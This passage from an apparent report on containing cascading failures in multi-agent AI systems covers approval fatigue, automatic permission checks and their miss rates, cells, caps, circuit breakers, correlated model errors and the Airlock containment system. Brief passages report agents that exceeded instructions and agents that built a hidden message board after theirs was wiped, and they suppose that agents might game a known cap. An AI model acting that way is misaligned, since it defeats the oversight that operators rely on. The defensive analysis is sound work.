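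Detection takes time to set up, though. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before adjusting the detection rules, and starting with the riskiest agents. Those agents keep running during this period, when the rules are least reliable. Rate limits and holds are especially useful then because they don't need a baseline.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

According to the SEC order, Knight Capital had almost an hour and a half between the first sign of its fault and the opening of the market.

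| Date or time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using a routine called Power Peg but left it on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was full, and didn't retest the routine |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installed new code on a few servers at a time and missed one of the eight |
| 1 August, about 8:01 a.m. | The first of 97 e-mails reported the error "Power Peg disabled" |
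| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping |
| About 45 minutes later | Knight stopped the orders |

The new code handled orders for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. To switch it on, Knight's programmers reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On the eighth server, that setting still switched on Power Peg.

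Knight had released the code in stages, but this didn't reveal the mistake, probably because the orders that used the setting didn't arrive until the programme began. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident.

Customers' orders for pre-market trading triggered the e-mails. The e-mails mentioned both SMARS and Power Peg, so Knight's reaction window began almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody used them even after the open, when staff were searching for the cause.

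Once the market opened, SMARS made about 89,000 trades a minute. Knight's final loss of more than $460 million averaged over $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, although the amount wasn't settled until Knight had dealt with the unwanted shares. Other investors were also affected. In 37 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

PMON, the monitoring tool that senior staff were watching, sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind during heavy trading and gave inaccurate figures. Knight had no procedure for serious incidents, and its engineers searched for the cause while SMARS was still connected to the market. The SEC said that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

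Better alerts and procedures would have saved Knight a lot of money, but people could not have enforced the firm's $2 million limit on one of its accounts. Knight's positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, a pace that would have taken the account past its limit in less than a second. Even a five-minute response would have cost about $50 million at the average rate. Only software that checked orders before they left the firm could have acted in time. Knight already had automatic stops for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

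Federal rules already required checks of this kind. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply fully by the end of November 2011. Brokers must have controls that block orders that have the wrong price or size, look like duplicates, or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

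Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. In the review, staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. For example, one control kept order prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, such as the 212 that caused the loss. The chief executive then signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, wording the SEC treated as an unintentional drafting error.

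Knight paid $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight might have found the gap before August 2012 by sending SMARS a test order and checking whether anything stopped SMARS from filling it twice.

### Human approval and its limits

If a person has to approve an action before it happens, the action waits until they decide, so in principle there is no time pressure. But under the false rule, the shop's five agents would produce a refund every two seconds, and a reviewer who tried to keep up would have little time to check each one before approving it.

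Claude Code, a programming agent, has traditionally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high rate doesn't by itself prove inattention, because most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% were bad. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to consider.

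An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, including about 17% of those that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses another language model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

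Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files were at stake. They may have missed more than people would in real work.

 The sharp decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, since all the testers worked under the same conditions.

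The automatic check makes mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had exceeded its instructions, the check let 17% through. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Even an inattentive reviewer can be useful against a repeated fault. If the shop's reviewer had a 13.6% chance of spotting each bad refund, and the first rejection stopped all the agents, about six bad refunds would get through on average, costing about $300. At 5%, about 19 would get through, costing $950. These figures assume that the reviewer has an independent chance of catching each refund. If the reviewer has also read the false rule and believes it, every refund will look correct. The reviewer would also have only one chance to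 catch a single command that deletes the customer database.

### Approval only for irreversible actions

Asking reviewers only about actions that nobody can undo would save their attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that there would be few of these. Among 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would need approval for about eight, few enough for a person to consider each one properly.

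Anthropic's Claude model classified these calls, and it couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. The share of irreversible actions would be much higher for the shop's refund agents, because the shop can't simply take back money it has sent. The same study found a human involved in 73% of calls, but this is an upper bound because the model sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

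A more basic weakness of the proposal is that whether an action is reversible can depend on what other agents do. Suppose one of the shop's agents deletes old backups of the order database to save space. This does little harm while the database is intact, because the shop can make a new backup. Another agent reorganises the database, which is also safe while a backup exists. If both act on the same afternoon and the reorganisation goes wrong, the orders are lost. A reviewer who considered each action separately that morning would have correctly judged both harmless.

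The AWS outage began in much the same way, with two routine steps that did harm only in combination.

Small actions can also add up. The shop might decide that an irreversible $50 refund is too small to need approval, and then lose $30,000 in 600 refunds. Anthropic had to judge each call in isolation, so its study can't show how common such combinations are, and the 0.8% leaves out actions that look harmless but become irreversible together.

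The shop can cover some of these cases by tracking totals. The payment system could ask for approval when refunds pass $1,000 in an hour, and show the reviewer the total instead of the latest $50 refund. Before each deletion, software can check whether another copy still exists. Claude Code's automatic check treats a chain of linked commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the check examines what the program would do. This helps within one session, but it wouldn't catch the two agents that destroyed the orders if each had its own session and reviewer.

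Requiring approval for irreversible actions is still a sensible minimum, and much better than asking about everything. Anthropic also opposes requiring approval for every action, arguing that it would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its study found that experienced users let Claude Code run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching and interrupting works well for programming, where a user can usually undo the last few minutes of work. It would not have worked at Knight, where staff were watching but couldn't keep up.

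### When delay slows the repair

Delays also slow the people and agents trying to stop a failure. If a rush of customers overloads the shop's website and it needs 20 more servers, an agent limited to starting one server a minute will take 20 minutes to provide them. Staged rollouts have the same drawback. Suppose the shop installs a security fix on its 40 machines in four groups of ten, an hour apart. Staging the installation limits the damage from a faulty fix to ten machines, but it also leaves the last ten open to attack for three extra hours when the fix works.

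Limits can slow down most of an agent's mistakes without slowing down containment if they let agents stop things faster than they can start them. The payment system can suspend refunds as soon as an agent orders it but require a manager to resume them. Withdrawing a permission could also take effect at once, while granting one waits for a check.

But stopping can also do harm, as AWS's health checks did. Knight's engineers probably thought that removing the new code was a safe return to an earlier version. Disconnecting SMARS would have been a safer first step, but it would also have done some harm, because SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares and customers were relying on it.

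Operators can prepare a short list of emergency actions, test them beforehand and exempt only those from the usual delays. For the shop, the list might include freezing refunds, restoring yesterday's rules and starting up to 20 servers. Each action still needs its own limit, because a faulty agent could use it too. For repairs that nobody foresaw, a named person could lift a delay for an hour, after which it would return automatically. Those repairs would still be delayed when nobody with that authority is available, so a shop that runs its agents at night has to decide whether to pay someone to be on call.

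## Blast radius: partitions, caps and automatic stops

Delays and approvals help only if somebody uses the time to check the agent's actions. If nobody does, the loss depends on how much a faulty agent can reach. The blast radius of a failure is the most damage it can do before something outside the failed part stops it. For example, if the shop's refund account holds $5,000 and only a manager can refill it, faulty refund agents can pay out at most $5,000.

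The shop can calculate this figure without knowing how likely a fault is. Two managers can agree on the $5,000 even if one puts the chance of a false refund rule at 1 in 10 a year and the other at 1 in 1,000. The spread number R depends on estimates of how often agents repeat a false claim. A blast radius depends on whether the limit holds, which an engineer can test by trying to exceed it. The blast radius covers only the kind of damage the shop has chosen to count, so keeping the refund account nearly empty doesn't stop an agent from leaking customers' addresses.

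*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) includes "blast radius control" among 28 designs for agents. The program runs in a sandbox, or closed-off area, surrounded by successive limits on files, network access, the rate of requests and finally the budget. Huang and Zhou recommend this design for actions that are safe one at a time but dangerous together. They think the designer's main problem is to find the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job, since tighter limits also reduce what the agent can do.

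### Cells

Shipbuilders divide a hull with bulkheads so that water from one leak can't fill the whole ship. Software engineers use the same word for barriers between parts of a system, which they often call cells. Each cell has its own programs, data and logins, and serves its own share of the customers.

Suppose the shop divides its 40 agents into eight cells of five. It has only five refund agents, so it gives refund work to three of the others. Each cell then has one refund agent, four other agents, its own notes and an eighth of the customers. A false rule in one cell's notes can reach only 5 of the 40 agents, even if every agent in the cell believes and copies it, so the shop doesn't need to know R. The other seven cells keep working while staff repair the faulty one.

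AWS's guidance for agent builders, *Predictable agent behavior*, divides the work by job instead. Each agent has one task, its own stored data and narrow permissions. Agents send messages through a queue that stores them, so a crashed agent doesn't hold up the agents that write to it, and messages that keep failing go to a separate queue. This contains crashes and slowdowns well, but if all the refund agents form one cell, a false refund rule can still affect every customer. AWS sells the queues and gives no measurements of how well the design works. AWS also warns that specialised agents tend to collect unrelated tools, which makes a failure in any one agent more damaging.

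Cells cost more to run because they can't share spare capacity. If complaints arrive independently, a shop that averages 400 a day will rarely receive more than about 440, so a single pool of agents needs capacity for about 440. If the shop divides the complaints among eight cells, each cell averages 50 but will sometimes receive 64, so together they need capacity for about 510. Information also spreads more slowly between cells. If one cell's agents discover that a supplier has changed its address, the agents in the other seven have to discover it themselves or wait for a person to tell them.

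### Caps and backups

The shop's refunds average $50, so each cell normally pays about $2,500 a day. If the payment system stops each cell at $4,000, a faulty cell can lose no more than that in a day. But a fault in all eight could cost $32,000, so the shop also needs a cap on the total, say $25,000. Once faulty cells have used up the total cap, though, customers of healthy cells have to wait too.

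A daily cap limits the loss per day, but the blast radius also depends on how many days the fault lasts. If a cell goes wrong on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday evening, the cap may have reset three times. The shop could require a manager to renew each day's allowance, but then refunds stop whenever the manager is away. Small errors are harder to contain. A mistake that adds $1,400 a day to one cell's refunds doesn't push the total to the $4,000 cap on a normal day, yet it costs $140,000 over 100 days. Finding it requires someone to compare refunds with complaints.

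A cap on deletions is better set as a share of all records, such as 1% a day, than as a number of files. If an agent may delete 100 files a day, one of them could be the customer database. The shop can also remove the agent's access to the database altogether.

A backup limits the damage only if the faulty agents can't reach it. If the agents that manage the order database can also delete its backups, one mistaken clean-up can destroy both. The shop could keep the backups in a separate account that no agent can log in to, and have a program in that account fetch the data so that the agents never write to it. It could also set the storage so that nobody can delete a copy for 30 days. With a copy every night, the shop can then lose at most about a day of orders, provided it notices the damage within 30 days. If a false price list has been in the database for 40 days, every remaining copy contains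 it. Restoring a backup also can't reverse a refund that has been paid or retrieve an address that has been sent outside the shop.

### One cause in every cell

The figure of 5 agents out of 40 applies only to faults that start inside one cell. Some faults have causes that are present in every cell.

| Cause | Cells it can reach | Agents it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| A false rule in one cell's notes | 1 | 5 |
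| Wrong delivery dates from the courier | 8 | 8 refund agents |
| A bad configuration file that goes to every agent | 8 | 40 |
| A weakness in the language model that every agent uses | 8 | 40 |

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses this problem for groups of agents that vote on risky changes. Data centre engineers already keep copies of data on different machines, racks and power supplies, because copies that share a power supply fail together. The paper applies the same idea to evidence. Suppose a change needs approval from three of five reviewing agents, and three of the five read the same out-of-date monitoring data. That one bad source can get the change approved. The paper measures a group's resilience by the smallest number of separate causes that could affect enough reviewers to approve a change, which here is one.

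They prove that adding reviewers can't raise this number while the threshold stays at three, since the same three misled agents are still enough. Raising the threshold to four would help, because a second cause would have to mislead one of the others. Running the reviewers on different models doesn't help if they all read the same data. Two or three reviewers on one model can be more resilient if they have separate sources, though not against a weakness in the model itself. The number covers only the causes someone has listed, and discovering another shared cause can only lower it or leave it the same. He and Yu support the theory with simulations of faults they programmed themselves, so we don't yet know how well operators can list causes in practice.

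Using different models in different cells limits the effect of one model's weakness only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and in tests they often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random guessing. On a second set, with 349 models and more answer choices, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it marks shared mistakes as correct, and a checking agent in the shop would have the same weakness.

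*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more extreme result. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

A simple formula shows what correlation does to a group. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n agents, the group is worth about

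n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured ρ at 0.68 for forecasting agents on the same model and 0.40 for agents on different models. Ten agents are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters on one model and 2.2 on mixed models. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand agents on mixed models would be worth only about 2.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible reasons, and notes that some models may have seen some of the answers in training.

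Similar results come from two other kinds of work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises a study by Nogueira and others in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote of five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if their errors had been independent. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two capable models from different companies failed together more often than two weak models from the same company did.

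Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, while agents in a shop do more than pick from a list. A question with one tempting wrong option would probably mislead people in the same way. Mixing models does bring some benefit, since 2.2 is more than 1.4. But a shop that runs four cells on one company's model and four on another's shouldn't assume that half will survive a weakness in either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave, because a count of providers may overstate the variety.

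Including parts that use no language model gives better protection. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a system of 21 agents that build investment portfolios, warns that shared errors could turn 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". Besides mixing models, it suggests adding ordinary optimisation programs, which don't rely on a language model. The payment system's $25,000 cap would likewise hold even if all 40 agents acted on the same false rule.

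### How a circuit breaker works

A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when it crosses a set threshold. The breaker in a house cuts the current when too much flows, and somebody resets it by hand. In software, a breaker usually sits between a program and a service it uses, and it resets itself. Normally it passes requests on and counts the failures. When there are too many, it trips and refuses every request for a set period, perhaps a minute. Then it lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it returns to normal, and if they fail, it refuses requests for the same period again. This works well against overloads that retries make worse, because the refused requests never reach the server.

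The shop normally pays about 50 refunds an hour, so it could add a breaker that trips at 100. Before the shop divided its agents into cells, the false rule made the five refund agents pay 30 refunds a minute. Staff took 20 minutes to stop them, and the shop lost $30,000. The breaker would have stopped them in a little over three minutes, after a loss of about $5,000. But it would also trip after a flood at the courier's depot, when 600 legitimate refunds are due in an hour.

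A breaker that compares refunds with complaints avoids this. The false rule makes agents refund old orders that nobody has complained about, while in the flood every refund comes with a complaint. A breaker set to trip when refunds exceed complaints by 20 stops the false rule after 40 seconds and $1,000 in refunds, and the flood doesn't trip it.

The automatic reset is a poor fit for this kind of fault. A trial request to a crashed server fails, which shows that the fault remains. But a trial refund under the false rule succeeds because the bank has no reason to refuse it, so the breaker would close again and the losses would resume. Someone has to find out why refunds rose before switching them back on.

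### The record from financial markets

Stock and futures exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades. The best-known success was during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

An investment firm was using a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and sold them on. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. With few other buyers, the fast traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. They made the feedback loop worse even though, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash*, they didn't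 change their pattern of trading as prices fell.

At 2:45:28 p.m. a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through (IFM, 2011). The safeguard exists to prevent a cascade in which each fall in price sets off automatic sell orders. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, buying interest had grown, and the price began to recover. The pause interrupted the cascade without stopping the selling program that had started it. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program continued until 2:51, by then in a rising market.

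The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders, and it urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere. CME was hardly neutral, and it also played down the role of the selling program, which it said made up less than 5% of sales in the steepest part of the fall. However, slides from the SEC (2010) also date the start of the rebound from the pause. The timing supports CME's account, but this is a single case, and the price might have turned anyway. An advisory committee later judged that the pause had worked well but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, thought five seconds could be too short after a major news event.

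China fared much worse with the breaker it introduced for its whole stock market in January 2016, which tripped when prices fell by 5%. It tripped on 4 and 7 January, two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the breaker failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation.

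*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for what traders call the magnet effect. Investors who expect a halt know they won't be able to sell during it, even if bad news arrives, so some sell before it starts. Their sales push the price towards the threshold, which makes the halt more likely and leads others to sell too.

Chen and colleagues modeled a market mathematically with and without a breaker, then compared the model's predictions with E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As prices approached the threshold, trading increased, sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate. This matches the model, but markets in free fall are volatile for other reasons too, and the data include no identical market without a breaker for comparison. In the model, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, and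 it does more good when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen recommends setting the threshold well outside a market's normal swings. China's market was more volatile than the American one, yet its threshold was tighter than the 7% drop that triggers the first American halt. Chen also recommends looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price alone. The American breaker tripped only once between 1988 and early 2020, then four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Chen saw no obvious sign in the March 2020 data that the market had stopped working, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

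### Which lessons apply to software agents

The advice about thresholds applies directly to the shop's refund breaker. If it trips in every busy week, it does more harm than good, and staff will soon switch it off. Comparing refunds with complaints serves the same purpose in the shop as monitoring a market for disorder instead of price.

The lesson of the five-second pause applies much less well to agents. The pause worked because traders who hadn't caused the problem had time to place orders. If the shop pauses its refund agents for five seconds, they resume with the same false rule in their notes. A short pause helps agents only if the problem is a temporary overload, or if something useful, such as a check of the notes, happens during the pause.

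The magnet effect depends on people foreseeing a halt and trying to act before it. Ordinary trading or payment software doesn't do this unless somebody has programmed it to, but an agent built on a language model might. If its instructions mention that ordering stops at $10,000 a day, a stock agent with a long list of tasks could place tomorrow's orders today and bring the stop closer. Customers could also rush to claim refunds if they learned that the shop stops paying refunds at $25,000. Chen and colleagues studied investors, so their results are a reason to test agents for this behaviour but only weak evidence that agents will show it.

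### Stopping one agent, all agents, or only those affected

Once a breaker trips or an alert arrives, the simplest thing to stop is either the agent that made the mistake or the whole system. Zhan and colleagues built Airlock, the system with the delegation rule described earlier, to make it possible to stop only the work that the fault has reached.

Airlock traces contamination by recording what each agent reads. The program on each machine that checks the agents' actions also logs every message, file and outside action in order. A central coordinator combines the logs into a map of influence. If agent B read a file from agent A, the map has an arrow from A to B, and each conversation has an arrow to the next one that shares its memory. When an alert identifies a bad file, the coordinator follows the arrows forward from it. An agent counts as contaminated only if it read the file after the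 file went bad. If an agent doesn't declare which of its inputs it used, Airlock treats them all as used, so it may stop some healthy work but shouldn't miss any contaminated work.

The coordinator can then respond in two ways. Full quarantine pauses every contaminated agent and blocks its outside actions. The "optimized cut" looks for the least disruptive set of switches that separates the contaminated agents from the actions the operator wants to protect. It might withdraw an assistant's permission to control lamps, for example, while letting it answer questions. Because agents keep working during the search, Airlock first imposes a broad hold. It waits until every machine has confirmed the order and sent its log up to that moment before releasing the healthy parts.

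In one test, a planning agent gave a smart-home assistant a schedule with a wrong entry. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work, 15 of 81 tasks were already contaminated and 7 wrong lamp commands had gone out (medians). Another 13 commands were still to come, the first due 7.6 seconds later. Stopping the planner would have been useless by then, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Emptying the queue of pending commands wouldn't have helped much either. In seven other test workflows, only 1 of the 76 actions that Airlock could still have prevented was in the queue when the alert arrived, and the rest would come from agents that hadn't yet done their work.

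Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the built-in controls of two widely used systems for connecting agents, Google's A2A and LangGraph.

| Response to a false output | Runs with no further harm after the alert | Healthy work kept without redoing it |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier saved state | 18 of 18 | 16% |
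| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The last column gives medians. Returning to a saved state eventually completed the healthy work but repeated 25 outside actions, which would be a serious problem if they were payments. When Zhan and colleagues compared matching runs, the difference between Airlock's two methods, quarantine and the cut, was small and could have been chance. But when a fault spread very fast, quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work, while the cut kept all of it.

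They also tested Airlock with real lamps and six combinations of language models. In every run with a false calendar entry, the model that read the entry treated it as true. After the alert, no wrong lamp command or announcement went through in any run with Airlock, and a separate recorder confirmed this for the lamps. When the error began with the planner, quarantine stopped the assistant from answering at all, while the cut let it answer five of six questions correctly. But in the earlier smart-home test, the cut let the assistant keep giving answers based on the bad schedule, about 33 per run after a late alert. Zhan and colleagues had classed answers as outputs that needed no protection. An operator who makes the same choice needs to be sure that nobody acts on the answers.

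Control messages take time, so a stop can arrive too late. Containment usually took about 0.2 seconds in the main tests, but about 1 in 100 commands to the busiest machine took 2.3 seconds or more. Airlock therefore selects only switches predicted to take effect before the harmful action. When the researchers added a four-second delay, a version without this rule let a wrong action through in 1 of 12 runs.

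The Airlock prototype works for roughly ten agents on three machines. With 63 agents spread over 63 simulated sites, the logs arrived up to 91 seconds late, and harmful actions got through in 21 of 22 runs. Even then, Airlock never wrongly reported that it had contained the fault. The shop's 40 agents would probably be too many for one coordinator, but each cell of five could have its own.

Airlock also needs an alert that identifies the right source, and the researchers supplied one in most of the tests. Its own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its authority or its time limit. The false refund rule involves neither kind of fault, so the shop would need another way to detect it.

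Finally, Zhan and colleagues assume that faulty agents don't adapt to evade the system. An honest agent with a false belief fits this assumption. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluations, which built a second message board after the company wiped the first, come much closer to violating it. If an agent passes information through a channel that Airlock doesn't record, the map will be wrong and the cut will miss that channel.

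Stopping everything is safer when nobody trusts the map, and for some work it causes little disruption. If the shop stops all refunds for an hour, about 50 customers wait an hour longer, which is minor when the false rule is costing $1,500 a minute. Selective containment is worth the extra machinery mainly where a full stop would itself do harm, such as if the same agents ran a hospital's heating.

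### Safety devices that cause failures

Perrow's warning that safety devices add interactions applies to everything described so far. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who had studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, extended the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that extra safeguards can make a system less safe in three ways. They may fail from the same cause as the part they protect, or introduce a new cause of failure. People may check less carefully when they know others are checking too, and they may take bigger risks when they feel protected.

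Safety measures have sometimes caused failures or made them worse. In 1966, a metal plate that designers had added as a safety measure came loose inside the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, melting some of the fuel. During the Flash Crash, many firms' trading programs stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond the firms' safety limits. Each stop protected one firm, but together the stops removed buyers from the market just when they were needed.

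Firms already take bigger risks with agents. Huang and Zhou point out that Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI, can offer a "full-auto" mode because its sandbox limits the damage. That trade-off is reasonable if the sandbox holds, but if it fails, users will also have stopped watching the agent.

Adding more of the same safeguard soon stops helping, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose any one of the shop's refund breakers can stop all refunds. Each breaker independently misses 10% of faults, and all of them miss another 1% because they read the same wrong count of complaints. Each breaker also trips by mistake on 1% of days.

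| Breakers | Share of faults that all of them miss | Days a year with a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 4 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 7 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 11 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 14 |

The second breaker is probably worth having. The fourth prevents almost nothing and adds three or four more days with a false stop. A different kind of breaker, such as one that checks the bank's own records, would do more good than two more copies because it could catch some of the 1%.

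The best reply to Perrow and Sagan is that some limits add much less complexity than others. The payment system's cap adds up the day's refunds and compares the total with one number. It doesn't read the notes, use a language model or depend on the agents' own reports, and the shop can test it every month by trying to pay a refund that would exceed it. Airlock has about 26,000 lines of code, and every message between agents passes through it, so a fault in it could stop all of them. A firm should therefore start with simple caps and cells, and add something like Airlock only if those would stop too much useful work.

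Simple limits can still do harm when their information is wrong, as AWS's health checks did when they removed working servers. Designers also have to decide what a limit does when it gets no information. If the refund breaker loses its count of complaints, it should stop refunds, because a late refund does little damage. If monitoring fails for the agents that start servers, they should keep running under a fixed cap, because stopping them during a rush could take the website down.

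## Whether limits are worth their price before any incident

Even a simple cap has a price, and the argument for paying it before any incident has four premises:

1. A serious cascade is likely enough to matter.
2. The limit would make it rarer or smaller.
3. The reduction in expected loss is worth more than the limit costs.
4. Waiting for more evidence would be worse than acting now.

A firm can agree that a limit is worth having and still think it should adopt it later, so the premise about waiting needs its own argument.

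### An expected-loss calculation

Suppose a British retailer's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing a cascade that costs £5 million. Without a limit, the expected loss is 2% × £5 million = £100,000 a year. A limit that removes 80% of that loss saves £80,000 a year. If the limit costs £30,000 a year, the retailer is £50,000 a year better off on average.

If the chance is only 0.5%, the expected loss is £25,000 and the limit saves £20,000. The limit then costs £10,000 a year more than it saves.

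The limit breaks even at a chance of 0.75%. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a rare event that precisely, but the retailer doesn't need to. If it thinks 2% and 0.5% are equally likely, the average is 1.25%, so the limit is worth £50,000 a year and the retailer should buy it.

The 80% reduction in expected loss is also an estimate. A limit could achieve it by cutting the chance of a cascade from 2% to 0.4%, or by cutting the loss from £5 million to £1 million. Engineers can check the smaller loss more easily, by trying to exceed the cap. If they don't test it, the true reduction may be zero, as it was for Knight Capital's unconnected limit. If the chance of a cascade is 2%, the limit has to remove at least 30% of the expected loss to pay for itself.

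The cost has to include the software, false stops and the useful work that agents can no longer do. If the limit wrongly halts sales twice a year, at £25,000 each time, its total cost is £80,000 and the retailer gains nothing from it even at 2%.

The calculation so far treats a 2% chance of losing £5 million as no worse than a certain loss of £100,000. That is reasonable for a company with billions but not for one with £6 million. Economists often model the difference by assuming that every halving of a firm's money is equally bad. On that assumption, the smaller company should be willing to pay about £166,000 a year for the limit at a 2% chance and about £43,000 at 0.5%, so it should buy the limit in both cases.

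### Ten years without an incident

The retailer has run automated systems for ten years without a cascade, but that record barely helps it choose between a yearly chance of 2% and one of 0.5%. Ten clean years are 82% likely at 2% (0.98¹⁰) and 95% likely at 0.5%.

If the retailer began by thinking a 0.5% and a 2% annual chance of an incident equally likely, then after its clean record so far it should put the odds at about 54 to 46 in favour of 0.5%. This lowers the value of the limit only from £50,000 to about £48,000 a year. The retailer would need about 150 clean years before 0.5% became ten times as likely as 2%.

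Surgeons have the same problem with complications they have never seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use the "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If an event has not happened in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. After 300 operations without a death, for example, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is at most about 1%.

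The rule comes from the probability of n clean trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each trial has a chance p of failure. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for more than 30 trials, so it is rough for ten years. It gives an upper limit of 30% a year, while the exact figure is 26%. Either way, the retailer's record can't rule out a chance many times higher than the 0.75% at which the limit pays for itself. Ruling out a chance above 0.75% would take about 400 clean years.

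Four hundred similar firms could together collect those years of records in a single year, but only if their risks were independent. Firms whose agents run on the same language model and the same cloud service could all have a quiet year and then fail together. Old records also become less useful when firms replace their software, and most of the retailer's ten years of records probably predate its use of language models.

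### Losses that fall on others

Suppose 70% of the £5 million loss would fall on the retailer's customers and suppliers. The retailer would lose only £1.5 million, so at a 2% chance it counts the limit's benefit as £24,000 a year. It declines to pay £30,000 for the limit, even though the limit is worth £80,000 to everyone combined.

Links between firms weaken the incentive further. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags carefully and still load a dangerous bag from another airline. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied protection against such risks, including in computer networks. They found that identical firms often have two stable outcomes, one in which every firm invests in protection and one in which none does.

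Suppose ten retailers' agents are so closely linked that a cascade at one reaches them all. Each retailer has a 2% yearly chance of starting a cascade, and each can lose £5 million no more than once a year. A limit cuts a retailer's chance of starting a cascade to 0.4% and costs £70,000 a year.

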